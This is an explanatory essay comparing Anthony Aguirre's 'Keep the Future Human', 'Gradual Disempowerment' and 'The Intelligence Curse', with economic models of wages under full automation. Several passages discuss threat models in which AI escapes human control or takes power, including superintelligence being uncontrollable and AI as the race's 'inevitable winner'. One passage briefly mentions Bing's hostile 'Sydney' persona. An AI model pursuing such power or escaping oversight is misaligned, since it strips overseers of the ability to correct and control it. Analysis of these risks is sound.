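# Keep the Future Human's argument that AGI would replace rather than empower humans

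## Why Anthony Aguirre says AGI is built to replace people

*Keep the Future Human* (2025) is an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several of the largest technology companies are trying to build. Aguirre argues that AGI would replace the people who might have used it, because it would act on its own and do nearly any kind of mental work at the level of top human experts. He therefore disagrees with its developers, who usually describe it as a powerful tool. He expects people who live alongside such systems to lose their paid work, then their say in important decisions, and eventually control of civilization. So he wants governments to prohibit AGI and companies to build other kinds of AI.

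Aguirre holds a chair in the physics of information at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and has done much of his research in cosmology. He helped create Metaculus, a forecasting website, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology and that he now runs. The essay gives his own opinion and not the institute's official position, though the institute publishes and promotes it. He posted a first version in November 2023, in which he wrote of "superhuman general-purpose AI," and rewrote it in March 2025 around AGI and a definition of his own. (He had some help from Claude and ChatGPT with editing and with finding holes in the argument, and puts their part in it at three out of ten, on a scale he admits does not exist.)

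Economists distinguish between technologies that augment workers and technologies that substitute for them. A spreadsheet augments accountants by making each hour of their work more productive and more valuable. The automatic elevator substituted for elevator operators, whose work building owners no longer needed. Many machines augment some workers while replacing others.

Early chatbots mostly augmented people, if only because they answered a question and then waited for the next one. An AI agent takes a goal from the user, works out the steps and carries them out. Aguirre attributes the slow arrival of good agents to poor reliability. Errors compound, so a system that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a twenty-step task without a mistake only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54), while people do such tasks all day. When he rewrote the essay, AI companies were shifting from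 chatbots to agents, and he saw OpenAI's Deep Research, which carries out multi-step research by itself, as a strong move in that direction.

### Three properties and their overlap

Aguirre takes AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence." Autonomy is independence of action, generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. He counts a system as AGI if it has all three to a high degree, a combination he says only humans had when he wrote.

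| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | high | low | low |
| Small language model | low | high | low |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | low | low | high |
| Self-driving car | high | low | high |
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | high | high | low |
| Expert chatbot that only answers questions | low | high | high |
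| AGI | high | high | high |

Aguirre calls the systems above the last row Tool AI. He also includes more complete systems if people can reliably control them, which he defines strictly. People must make the key decisions. Where a system acts alone, its developer must be able to state the probability that it will overstep its limits and justify that number, as engineers do for aircraft parts. He thinks tools can be dangerous too, but he compares them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

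Aguirre believes that tools could deliver nearly everything people want from AGI. Physics already has nuclear physicists, he points out, and they need better instruments. Cures for diseases would come later without AGI, and he considers that delay a real drawback. On the Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human* website, the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the essay as saying that creating AGI is suicidal, that people are doing it for the benefits, and that they can have those benefits without it.

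AlphaFold and self-driving cars already do things that people used to do, but the word "replace" belongs only in the last row because a job is more than its tasks. Somebody also has to decide what to do next, move between different kinds of tasks and notice when something has gone wrong. When a system lacks one of the three properties, a person does what it can't: a biologist decides which protein to study and what to do with its shape, someone asks the chatbot questions and acts on the answers, and someone checks the limited assistant's work. That person may well become more valuable. Only a system with all three properties leaves nothing for a person to do, and an employer can then replace the person with the system.

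Aguirre mostly asserts that AGI could replace workers rather than arguing for it, and he attaches conditions. He writes that replacement is possible "by definition" for a job that someone can do on a computer, with little in-person contact outside the organization and no legal responsibility to outsiders. Physical work would follow once AGI began designing robots. These conditions exclude a fair number of jobs, including those of doctors who are responsible for diagnoses and auditors who sign accounts.

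### From wages to control

Aguirre's argument begins with labor. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition includes all three of Aguirre's properties and measures them against paid workers. Aguirre then considers what such systems would earn. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, and a large share of that pays for labor. If labor's share is half, an AI industry that captured a twentieth of that share would take in $2.5 trillion a year, which partly explains how much investors are putting in.

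Aguirre also says AI companies believe that nobody will pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but that employers will gladly pay that much to replace a worker. Taken literally, this is wrong, since design software for engineers and data terminals for traders cost that much per seat and don't replace their users. The underlying reasoning is better, because a tool that makes an $80,000 employee 10% more productive is worth at most about $8,000 a year to the employer, while a system that does the whole job is worth up to $80,000. Competition among AI suppliers could push the price far below $80,000, so that much of the gain would go to employers instead of AI companies, but a lower price would give employers more reason to replace workers.

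Aguirre doubts that people who lost their jobs to AGI would keep running things for long as owners, managers and voters. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* he describes a chief executive whose competitors use AGI aides, and a military commander whose enemy does. If they refuse such help, they fall behind. If they accept it, they repeatedly get good advice from a system that works through far more information than they can, many times faster. Checking a recommendation takes time that their rivals aren't spending, and overruling one usually makes the result worse, so their role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead." In the 2023 version, he added that a firm can take back a task it gave to today's AI, but once its strategy depends on reasoning that no employee can reproduce, it has nobody who can take over that work.

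AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk, lists an objection: people already own software that is far superior to them and makes many "decisions" on their behalf, and they do not generally seem disempowered by it. That is true, but this software is Tool AI. A route planner picks the turns, but the driver chooses the destination and can tell on arrival whether the planner did its job. The commander with an AGI aide also takes advice on which goals to pursue. Still, Aguirre has no precedent for software disempowering its users, which is a gap in his argument. His present-day examples are students, artists and programmers who feel they must use AI because others do, and he grants that this is pressure to delegate and not yet a loss of control.

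Aguirre says less about what deference would do to people's minds and culture. In a long list of harms, he gives one sentence each to intellectual dependence, in which people stop understanding the systems they live by, and to the end of human culture, which he thinks could come once nonhuman minds create, select or filter nearly all the text, music and film that most people consume. Even in the best case, he writes, people would be spoiled children. Neither harm requires AGI, though. Music generators and recommendation feeds are both narrow systems, and together they could fill most of a listener's day. Aguirre also expects companies to use Tool AI to make addictive content tailored to one person. He admits that the evidence of how far this has gone is poor. He cites an article that put AI's share of internet content at 10%, but notes that it gave no references and that no person had written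 it. These harms make his picture of an AGI future bleaker, but they give little reason to prohibit AGI in particular.

Aguirre's last argument is that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it, even if it were obedient. Governments and companies race toward AGI because they assume it will strengthen whoever has the most of it. If one of them owned an obedient AGI, power would collect in the owner's hands and everyone else would have less. Rival states would see a threat to their existence and have every reason to steal or destroy the system, and Aguirre knows of no institution that could house one without inviting attack. The owners, under pressure from rivals with their own systems, would also be in the position of the chief executive.

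Aguirre's strongest claim is that nobody could control superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humanity's combined expertise. He compares a person in command of one to a fern in command of General Motors. Even bylaws obliging the company to do what the fern wants would make no difference. He supports the claim with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics, which he paraphrases roughly as requiring a controller to have as many knobs and dials as the system has degrees of freedom. He concludes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact."

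Ashby's law is weaker than the paraphrase. In its simplest form, a regulator with R possible responses that faces D different disturbances cannot hold the outcome to fewer than D/R different states, and only disturbances that affect the outcome count. A thermostat with two settings keeps a room at a steady temperature even though the air has a vast number of degrees of freedom. So a person who cared about a few large outcomes might not need to follow everything a superintelligence did. Control becomes harder if the system works against the person, because each new tactic then counts as a disturbance. But whether it does so depends on whether it shares its owner's goals, which Ashby's law doesn't cover.

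Aguirre also grants that AGI at the level of human experts might be manageable, even if autonomous, since the world is already full of clever, autonomous people who are more or less manageable. His fern comparison depends on a further premise, that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence through competition and its own skill at improving AI. He thinks this is very likely but not inevitable, since a few holders of AGI who felt no pressure to race could still prevent it.

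In his November 2025 paper on superintelligence, *Control Inversion*, Aguirre divides meaningful control into five abilities, which are to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that people would be too slow to keep these abilities, even over a superintelligence whose goals matched their own. He compares them to a chief executive whose company runs 50 times as fast as the executive does, so that more than two weeks pass at the company during eight hours' sleep. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, found this "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435*. In his retelling, the staff mean well and learn to work around a boss who is hardly ever there.

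### Able to replace, built to replace, going to replace

Aguirre and his institute, the Future of Life Institute, use the word "replace" to make several different claims. In the essay, he writes that AGI *can* replace workers one for one. The institute's website for the essay has the slogan "We must not build AI to replace humans," which is about the purpose of building AI. In the institute's podcast episode *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), the thesis is a forecast that unchecked development "will almost inevitably lead to human replacement."

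The claim that AGI could do people's work follows from its definition, at least for the desk jobs Aguirre has in mind. Anyone who rejects that claim must be arguing that AGI cannot exist, which is a different dispute. But a definition cannot establish what developers want or what employers will do.

To show that developers want to replace workers, Aguirre cites OpenAI's definition of AGI, the size of the wage bill and his own experience of company leaders, who he says speak freely about it in private. Outsiders cannot check his account of those private conversations, and OpenAI's definition specifies how capable a system must be but not how it will be used. His best public evidence is an invitation from Y Combinator, a startup investor, for founders to build AI agents that automate work entirely, whereas earlier business software made workers a little more efficient. Y Combinator thought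 the opportunity might produce another hundred companies worth a billion dollars each.

The large developers describe AI differently. OpenAI writes on its website that AI "should work for people" by helping them pursue their own goals and increasing their capabilities. It also says it wants power to be broadly distributed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles for the company in 2026. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they focus less on AGI and more on the question of power than the 2018 charter did.

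Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is blunter. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes an AI that takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and does them "autonomously, in the way a smart employee would." Millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. This is very nearly Aguirre's AGI, and Amodei's company is trying to build it. Ojha's newsletter commentary, *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, summarizes Amodei's view that AI would be a "general labor substitute" because it could also do the jobs people would normally move into, including new ones. Amodei raises this as a danger, and worries about an underclass of people whom AI outcompetes at every kind of thinking. His essay is therefore good evidence that the head of a leading developer expects its product to substitute for people, but not that he wants it to.

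The claim that AGI is built to replace people is thus the least well supported of the claims, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. Aguirre may also need it least. If employers replace workers whenever that is cheaper, the developer's intentions hardly matter. A developer can sincerely want to extend people's abilities and still sell its system to a customer who uses it to close a department.

Much depends on what employers will do, and Amodei has also made the case against replacement. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he had cited two principles in a single exchange. The Jevons paradox is the nineteenth-century observation that greater efficiency can raise demand. When engines burned less coal for the same work, people found more uses for them and burned more coal in total. By analogy, cheaper legal or medical work might mean much more of it. Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes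 how bottlenecks limit speed. If AI does a fraction p of a job in almost no time, the whole job goes faster by a factor of 1/(1 − p). With nine-tenths of the job automated, it goes ten times faster, and the person who does the remaining tenth sets the pace and becomes the scarce part.

Both principles work only while p is less than 1, because at p = 1 no human bottleneck remains. Demand for legal advice could still grow enormously, but that would create work for more lawyers only if lawyers had to supply the advice. Amodei's reassurance applies to partial automation and Aguirre's warning to complete automation, so the two are compatible. The disagreement is over how close p will come to 1, and how soon. Legal responsibility and the wish to deal with a human being will hold p down in some jobs for a long time. In others, the quality of the AI is almost the only obstacle. Fortune noted Amodei's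 caveat that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did, so new work may come too late for people who lost their old jobs.

Aguirre writes that even without AGI, AI can and will augment people, empower them, make them more productive and also displace them. If governments prohibited AGI, AI agents would replace far fewer entire jobs, but he still thinks "huge labor displacement" is probable over a period of years. He recommends a universal basic income or a universal share in assets to soften it. He relies here on wage models by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators. For labor, then, the difference between a tool and a replacement depends on how much of a job AI takes over and how quickly.

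Aguirre also concedes in a footnote that the three properties in his definition are linked. Pushing hard on any one tends to raise the others, and it may be especially difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests deliberately training models to plan poorly, or training "oracles" to avoid questions about what to do. His own estimates are discouraging, though. For each human capability that AI still lacked, he estimated how it would reach human level. For agency, the pursuit of goals through planned action, he gave 5% to larger models alone, 90% to larger models combined with existing techniques, and 5% to new inventions. One existing technique is the wrapper, a program that feeds a chatbot's output back to it as new instructions. A wrapper is enough to turn a passive chatbot into an agent of sorts, so the expert chatbot in the table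 needs only modest engineering to move to the row beneath it.

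## Two related accounts: "Gradual Disempowerment" and "The Intelligence Curse"

Aguirre explains why an employer would replace a worker with AGI and why a chief executive would defer to it. He says less about why governments and markets, which now serve most people tolerably well, would stop doing so. Two other works from early 2025 focus on that question. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states look after people partly because they depend on people to function. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that companies and governments invest in people because it pays. On either account, people could lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it.

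### Institutions that need people

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, posted "Gradual Disempowerment" in January 2025 with five co-authors, including the computer scientists David Krueger and David Duvenaud. A version appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

AI researchers call a system "aligned" if it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole institutions, without implying that an aligned institution is just. Their argument has six steps:

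1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems depend on human labor and thought.
3. As AI takes over the labor and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
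5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when a company uses its profits to get favorable laws.
6. If all of them drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on implicit alignment, which is hard to notice because no society has ever been without it. A government that orders its soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that they might refuse. That risk protects the crowd even where there are no elections, and the protection would disappear if the government could send machines.

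People are both the economy's main customers and its main suppliers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP when GDP is measured by spending, and pay for labor makes up about 60% when it is measured by income. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it to earn a living, and the customer buys it with money earned from work. If AI did all that work, the money would by default stop going to workers, who would then have less say over what the economy produces.

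Companies would have several reasons to replace workers with AI. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers it runs on. Employers also owe minimum wages and social security contributions for people and nothing comparable for software. The change can begin before AI can do the work, because students who expect AI to take over a skill have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it, which makes people less competitive.

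The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose influence. They might live comfortably on shares or a basic income while AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what to build and buy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even if entertainment cost almost nothing.

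### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and beliefs as things that compete and spread, much as organisms do. Until now, all of these have needed people to hold and spread them. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with those communities, which roughly limited how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that write, select and pass on material could remove this limit, because an ideology would no longer need human believers to survive.

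"Gradual Disempowerment" gives the early example of "Sydney," a moody and sometimes hostile character that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and both went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behavior in models from other companies. Sydney is a good example of a pattern that machines reproduce easily, but it doesn't yet show a culture that can continue without people, who did most of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating.

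A culture can also flourish while its members lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better artistic tools, wider audiences and stronger ties between communities than before, but remain marginal within modern states. Human culture as a whole might end up in a similar position.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. "Gradual Disempowerment" follows the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need helped make governments more responsive. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. With AI, a state could tax the profits of AI companies, watch its population with automated surveillance and leave much of the drafting of laws to software. In the milder version of this future, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but politicians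 ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. In the harsher version, the state treats its citizens mainly as a risk to manage.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, only moves the problem from one system to another. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and cooperative. If citizens live on government payments instead, they depend on the state just when it has less reason to listen to them. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that if a basic income were people's only income, they could get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more, and many would become "full-time activists."

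Other corrections have similar drawbacks. A government that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains power over what they hear and think. Giving voters more direct control over the government exposes it to any influence AI has had on the culture. Harm can also spread from one system to another. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes toward smoking.

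Keeping people in their jobs might not be enough either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, extends the argument to teams of people and AI. If such a team works faster than its members would alone, it will win the business even when its work reflects their values less well. Implicit alignment depends on people's judgment as well as their presence, so important work could drift away from what people want even though people were nominally doing it.

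### From lost wages to lost incentives

Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, and Rudolf Laine published their essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*, in April 2025. They had read *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Duvenaud commented on their drafts. Their series discusses money more than *Gradual Disempowerment* does, and it begins with the office workplace.

Large companies have many junior employees and few senior ones. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior analyst's tasks 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. They think most companies would fire nobody at first and instead recruit fewer graduates, which attracts less attention. Layoffs would come later, perhaps in a recession or after a bad quarter, and would spread to managers and then executives as the systems improved. At a few companies, the board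 might eventually replace even the chief executive.

Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement." They admit that its last stage is their most speculative, and they expect regulation, unions and inertia to slow the whole process. They note that companies train future managers by giving them dull entry-level work. A company that stopped recruiting juniors would run short of experienced people some years later, which would give it another reason to automate more senior jobs.

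"The Intelligence Curse" uses the term "labor-replacing AI" for AI that does nearly all paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people. It argues that investors can already buy factories easily, but that talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Investors often can't recognize talent in a field they don't know, talent is scarce, and the best people tend to care more about their work than their salary. So a rich investor backs a handful of founders instead of trying to do the job with money alone.

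AI would remove these obstacles. Anyone with enough computing power could run a copy of the best AI researcher, which would have no vocation of its own to interfere with the work it was given. A venture capital fund could launch hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders. Capital would then buy results more easily than ever, and people without it would lose the usual way of acquiring it.

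Drago and Laine don't expect politics to reduce inequality. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions have come only from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. A person's standing might come to depend on what their family owned when labor-replacing AI arrived. They imagine someone explaining a position of power by saying that an uncle had worked at OpenAI.

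A government could in principle make up for lost wages by paying people. Drago and Laine's main claim is that it would also lose much of its reason to do so. They say that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. For example, most parents may always want a human teacher for their children. But if a state funds schools because educated citizens pay more tax, it loses that reason once those citizens' work is worth nothing. This differs from a simple prediction about automation, because the teacher could lose the job without AI being any better at teaching.

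Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They expect states under the intelligence curse to depend on AI companies to a similar degree. This would be a sign that governments' incentives had changed, but not that citizens were worse off, since Norwegians are prosperous even though their government relies heavily on oil.

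### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its citizens' work. Many such states grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine attribute much of this to incentives. A government that earns its money from oil needs pipelines and ports, but it gains little revenue from better schools.

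"The Intelligence Curse" takes its central example from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, one autocrat then ruled each for decades, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period and was still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89. Child mortality normally covers the first five years of life and infant mortality only the first, so if Eibl and Hertog's labels are right, using the same measure for both countries would show an even wider gap.

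The two countries had similar incomes, so the money cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, and otherwise to keep as much of the income as they can, so they build a welfare state when they have good reason to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine accept this explanation of Oman but doubt that it would help people living under an autocrat with advanced AI. Such a ruler could detect nearly every serious threat early, and armed drones might make an uprising hopeless. The ruler could also withdraw any concessions later.

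Drago and Laine treat Norway as an exception. Its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country ranks near the top for human development. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable and fairly honest bureaucracy when it found oil, and Drago and Laine conclude that institutions this good can break the curse. They also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Few countries have institutions as good as Norway's, though, and they take a long time to build.

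Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in two ways. Oil runs out, which gives even a neglectful ruler some reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs people to work the wells, run the ministries and serve in the army, while AI and robots could eventually do all of that.

Besides oil, they cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), a study by MacInnes and colleagues that Kulveit and colleagues also cite. It describes how bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. In both cases, the people rulers needed in order to fight gained influence. MacInnes and colleagues state the general rule that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

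### Where the three accounts differ

| | Aguirre | Kulveit and colleagues | Drago and Laine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI needed | AGI, with high autonomy, generality and intelligence at once | Many kinds of AI that improve step by step | AI that does nearly all paid work, though weaker systems start the process |
| Main cause of the loss | People delegate under competition, and AI may also seize power | Institutions stop needing people, and each one's failures worsen the others | Companies and states stop earning from people |
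| Who ends up with power | A few companies at first, then AI | AI systems, or nobody in particular | Mostly the owners of capital and AI, and governments |
| Is misaligned AI required? | No, but it makes matters worse | No, though critics disagree | No |
| Speed | Possibly a matter of years | Gradual, with no timetable | Gradual at first, then faster, with robotics as a bottleneck |

In Aguirre's argument, people stay necessary until AI has all three of his properties. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such a threshold. A surveillance system can make a government less afraid of protest without being general, and a recommendation feed can change what people watch without matching human experts. A society could therefore lose some of its implicit alignment while using only systems that Aguirre would count as tools.

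The accounts differ less about the end of the process. Institutions could do without people altogether only if AI filled nearly every role, including coordinating the rest. That would take either something much like AGI or a great many narrower systems that need no person to direct them. Gradual automation can also have sudden effects. In Kulveit and colleagues' sketch, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Drago and Laine fall in between. Their definition of labor-replacing AI describes something close to AGI, but in their account graduates would find it harder to get hired well before it arrived.

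The sharpest disagreement is over who would hold power afterward. Aguirre expects a handful of giant companies to absorb much of the economy and perhaps effectively merge with governments, but he regards AI itself as the "inevitable winner" of the race. Drago and Laine worry mostly about the AI's owners. Obedient AI doesn't reassure them, because the more faithfully it serves its owners, the more easily those owners can turn capital into results.

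Kulveit and colleagues think that even the owners could lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on their paper, challenges this by arguing that if people own the AI systems and the systems earn no wages, all the income still goes to people, although to very few of them. Even if AI systems were paid, competition among copies might push their wages down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax the rest. The notes' author also doubts that the heads of the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost power, since truthful AI advisers could warn them. He or she guesses that everyone losing power despite AI alignment being solved is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

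Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about owners by citing the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning capital doesn't guarantee power in a period of rapid growth, but because the entrepreneurs were also people, it leaves open whether AI systems could take power from owners. Duvenaud has since suggested how property rights might erode, including on a podcast from Aguirre's institute, *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*. He told 80,000 Hours that the resources one person uses might support millions of simulated beings who seemed more sympathetic and morally better, so keeping a "legacy human" around could come to look irresponsible.

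That route is possible, but it is long and requires a large change in what people believe. The objection in the notes therefore seems right about the paper's economic argument. That argument gives good reason to think that most people would lose influence, but much weaker reason to think that everyone would, unless the AI systems also failed to serve their owners. The paper's best-supported conclusion is thus close to Drago and Laine's. Duvenaud is far more pessimistic. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of the interview, he thinks there is a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, and that this could happen even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals.

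How fast any of this happens depends on whether AI keeps advancing without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts including Kulveit and colleagues', points out that they assume it will. Aguirre also assumes this when he describes the present course, although he believes governments could interrupt it. Drago and Laine expect progress in the physical world to be delayed until robots improve, so they think several countries and companies would reach advanced AI at roughly similar times. A slower transition would give people longer to notice what they were losing, but on Kulveit and colleagues' account, they would also have less and less power to do anything about it.

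## Would full automation make human work worthless?

In all three accounts, people lose influence partly because their work stops being worth much. Aguirre takes this claim from wage models by Anton Korinek and his collaborators, and the other two works draw on the same line of modelling, so their agreement about wages isn't independent evidence. Other economists dispute parts of the argument, including one who assumes AGI will arrive.

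### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat work as a collection of small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. They define AGI as AI that can do every task people can. In their model, machines take over harder tasks as computing power grows. The economy needs all the tasks, as a restaurant needs both cooks and waiters, so extra work on one task doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

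Automation can raise or lower wages. When machines take over a task, the people who did it can move to the remaining tasks, so the same number of workers produces more and each is worth more. But workers also become less scarce, because more of them compete for the remaining tasks. Building more machines helps workers by increasing demand for the work machines can't do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's shorter summary, describes a race between automation and capital accumulation.

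Suppose a product requires ten tasks in equal amounts. There are 100 workers, and a machine does as much as a worker at any task AI can handle. The labor market is competitive, so the wage equals what one more worker would add to output.

| Machines | Tasks left to people | Output | Wage per worker | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 180 | 5 | 20 | 0.20 | 100% |
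| 180 | 4 | 25 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 180 | 3 | 28 | 0.10 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 33 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 110 | 0.10 | 9% |

With four tasks left to people, 25 workers do each one, which is enough for 25 products. The 180 machines could do the other six tasks for 30 products, so some of them stand idle and workers are the scarce input. When AI can do a seventh task, there are too few machines for the automated tasks. Sixteen workers move over to those tasks, and output rises to 28 products. From then on, an extra worker adds no more output than an extra machine, and the wage falls by 60% even though people still do three tasks that no machine can.

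In general, workers lose their scarcity once the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds K/(K + L), where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. This threshold is 64% with 180 machines and 91% with 1,000. More machines therefore protect wages for longer but make the eventual fall steeper. With 1,000 machines, automating the last task raises output by a tenth and cuts the wage by nine-tenths.

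The illustration exaggerates labor's share because idle machines earn their owners nothing. Korinek and Suh also model a less extreme case with ten times as much capital as labor. In that case, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterward fall by about 85%.

So full automation doesn't make work worthless in this model, but it returns the wage to its level in an economy where machines do nothing. Korinek and Suh begin their simulations closer to the present, with machines already doing 61% of tasks and labor receiving 66% of income. Their figures imply that the wage falls from about 1.40 at the start of the simulations to 0.50 after the collapse, a loss of nearly two-thirds.

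Whether wages collapse depends on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. The argument for a maximum is that human brains have finite computing capacity. If there is no maximum and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages can grow indefinitely along with output, at about 2% a year. If there is a maximum and AI reaches it in 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If AI reaches it in five years, wages collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks untouched. In that case, wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make people scarce again.

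Wages can fall below their starting level only if something other than labor is scarce, such as land, minerals or energy. Korinek and Suh add an input of this kind that receives a tenth of all income. Once workers are no longer scarce, each tenfold increase in machines and workers combined lowers the wage by about a fifth. Rents rise at the same time, so the equations imply that the amount of land a day's wage can rent falls to a tenth. This is the model's best support for Kulveit and colleagues' fear that AI businesses could price people out of housing and food. Automated research pushes wages up, because better technology makes both workers and machines more productive, but Korinek and Suh don't combine this effect with the scarce input in one model.

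AGI as Aguirre defines it would not by itself complete the automation in this model, because he claims one-for-one replacement only for certain desk jobs, and people would still have plenty of other work until robots improve. Scarce human tasks can pay extremely well in the illustration, but it assumes that every worker can do every task. Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the hardest task they can do. In that case, a shrinking group of the most capable workers earns more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to the machine's wage.

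### The case for human work

People who doubt that AI could make human work worthless often appeal to comparative advantage. A country that is better at making everything can still gain from trading with a less productive one, because it can't use the same resources to make two products at once. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version of this argument in which AI is to people roughly as people are to ants. Even then, AI might trade with people for their work, since its own computing power would have better uses than doing that work.

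Human work could keep some value under full automation and still not pay enough to live on. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, calculates wages in an economy where AI can do any job given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Human work still earns a wage because it saves computing power. If copying a day of someone's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $50 worth of goods, an employer will pay that person at most $50. People could earn a good living if their work takes a lot of computing power to copy, but might not earn enough to live on if it takes little.

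Comparative advantage also doesn't mean that any essential job will be left to people alone. If AI did half of the essential tasks and people did the rest, output from AI's half would keep growing while output from the human half would not. The human half would then hold back the whole economy until someone used computing power for those tasks too. When two partners trade two goods, a large enough partner makes both and sets their relative price, and AI is that partner in Restrepo's model.

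Restrepo is still fairly optimistic about wages. If computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, average wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, moving them there can't raise total output, so they must already be earning at least that much outside it. Labor's share of income still goes to zero, because wages level off while computing power and output keep growing. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers, which would make those computers equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. He cites a long-run ceiling of 10^54, and at anything like that level the labor of billions of people would be a negligible part of the total.

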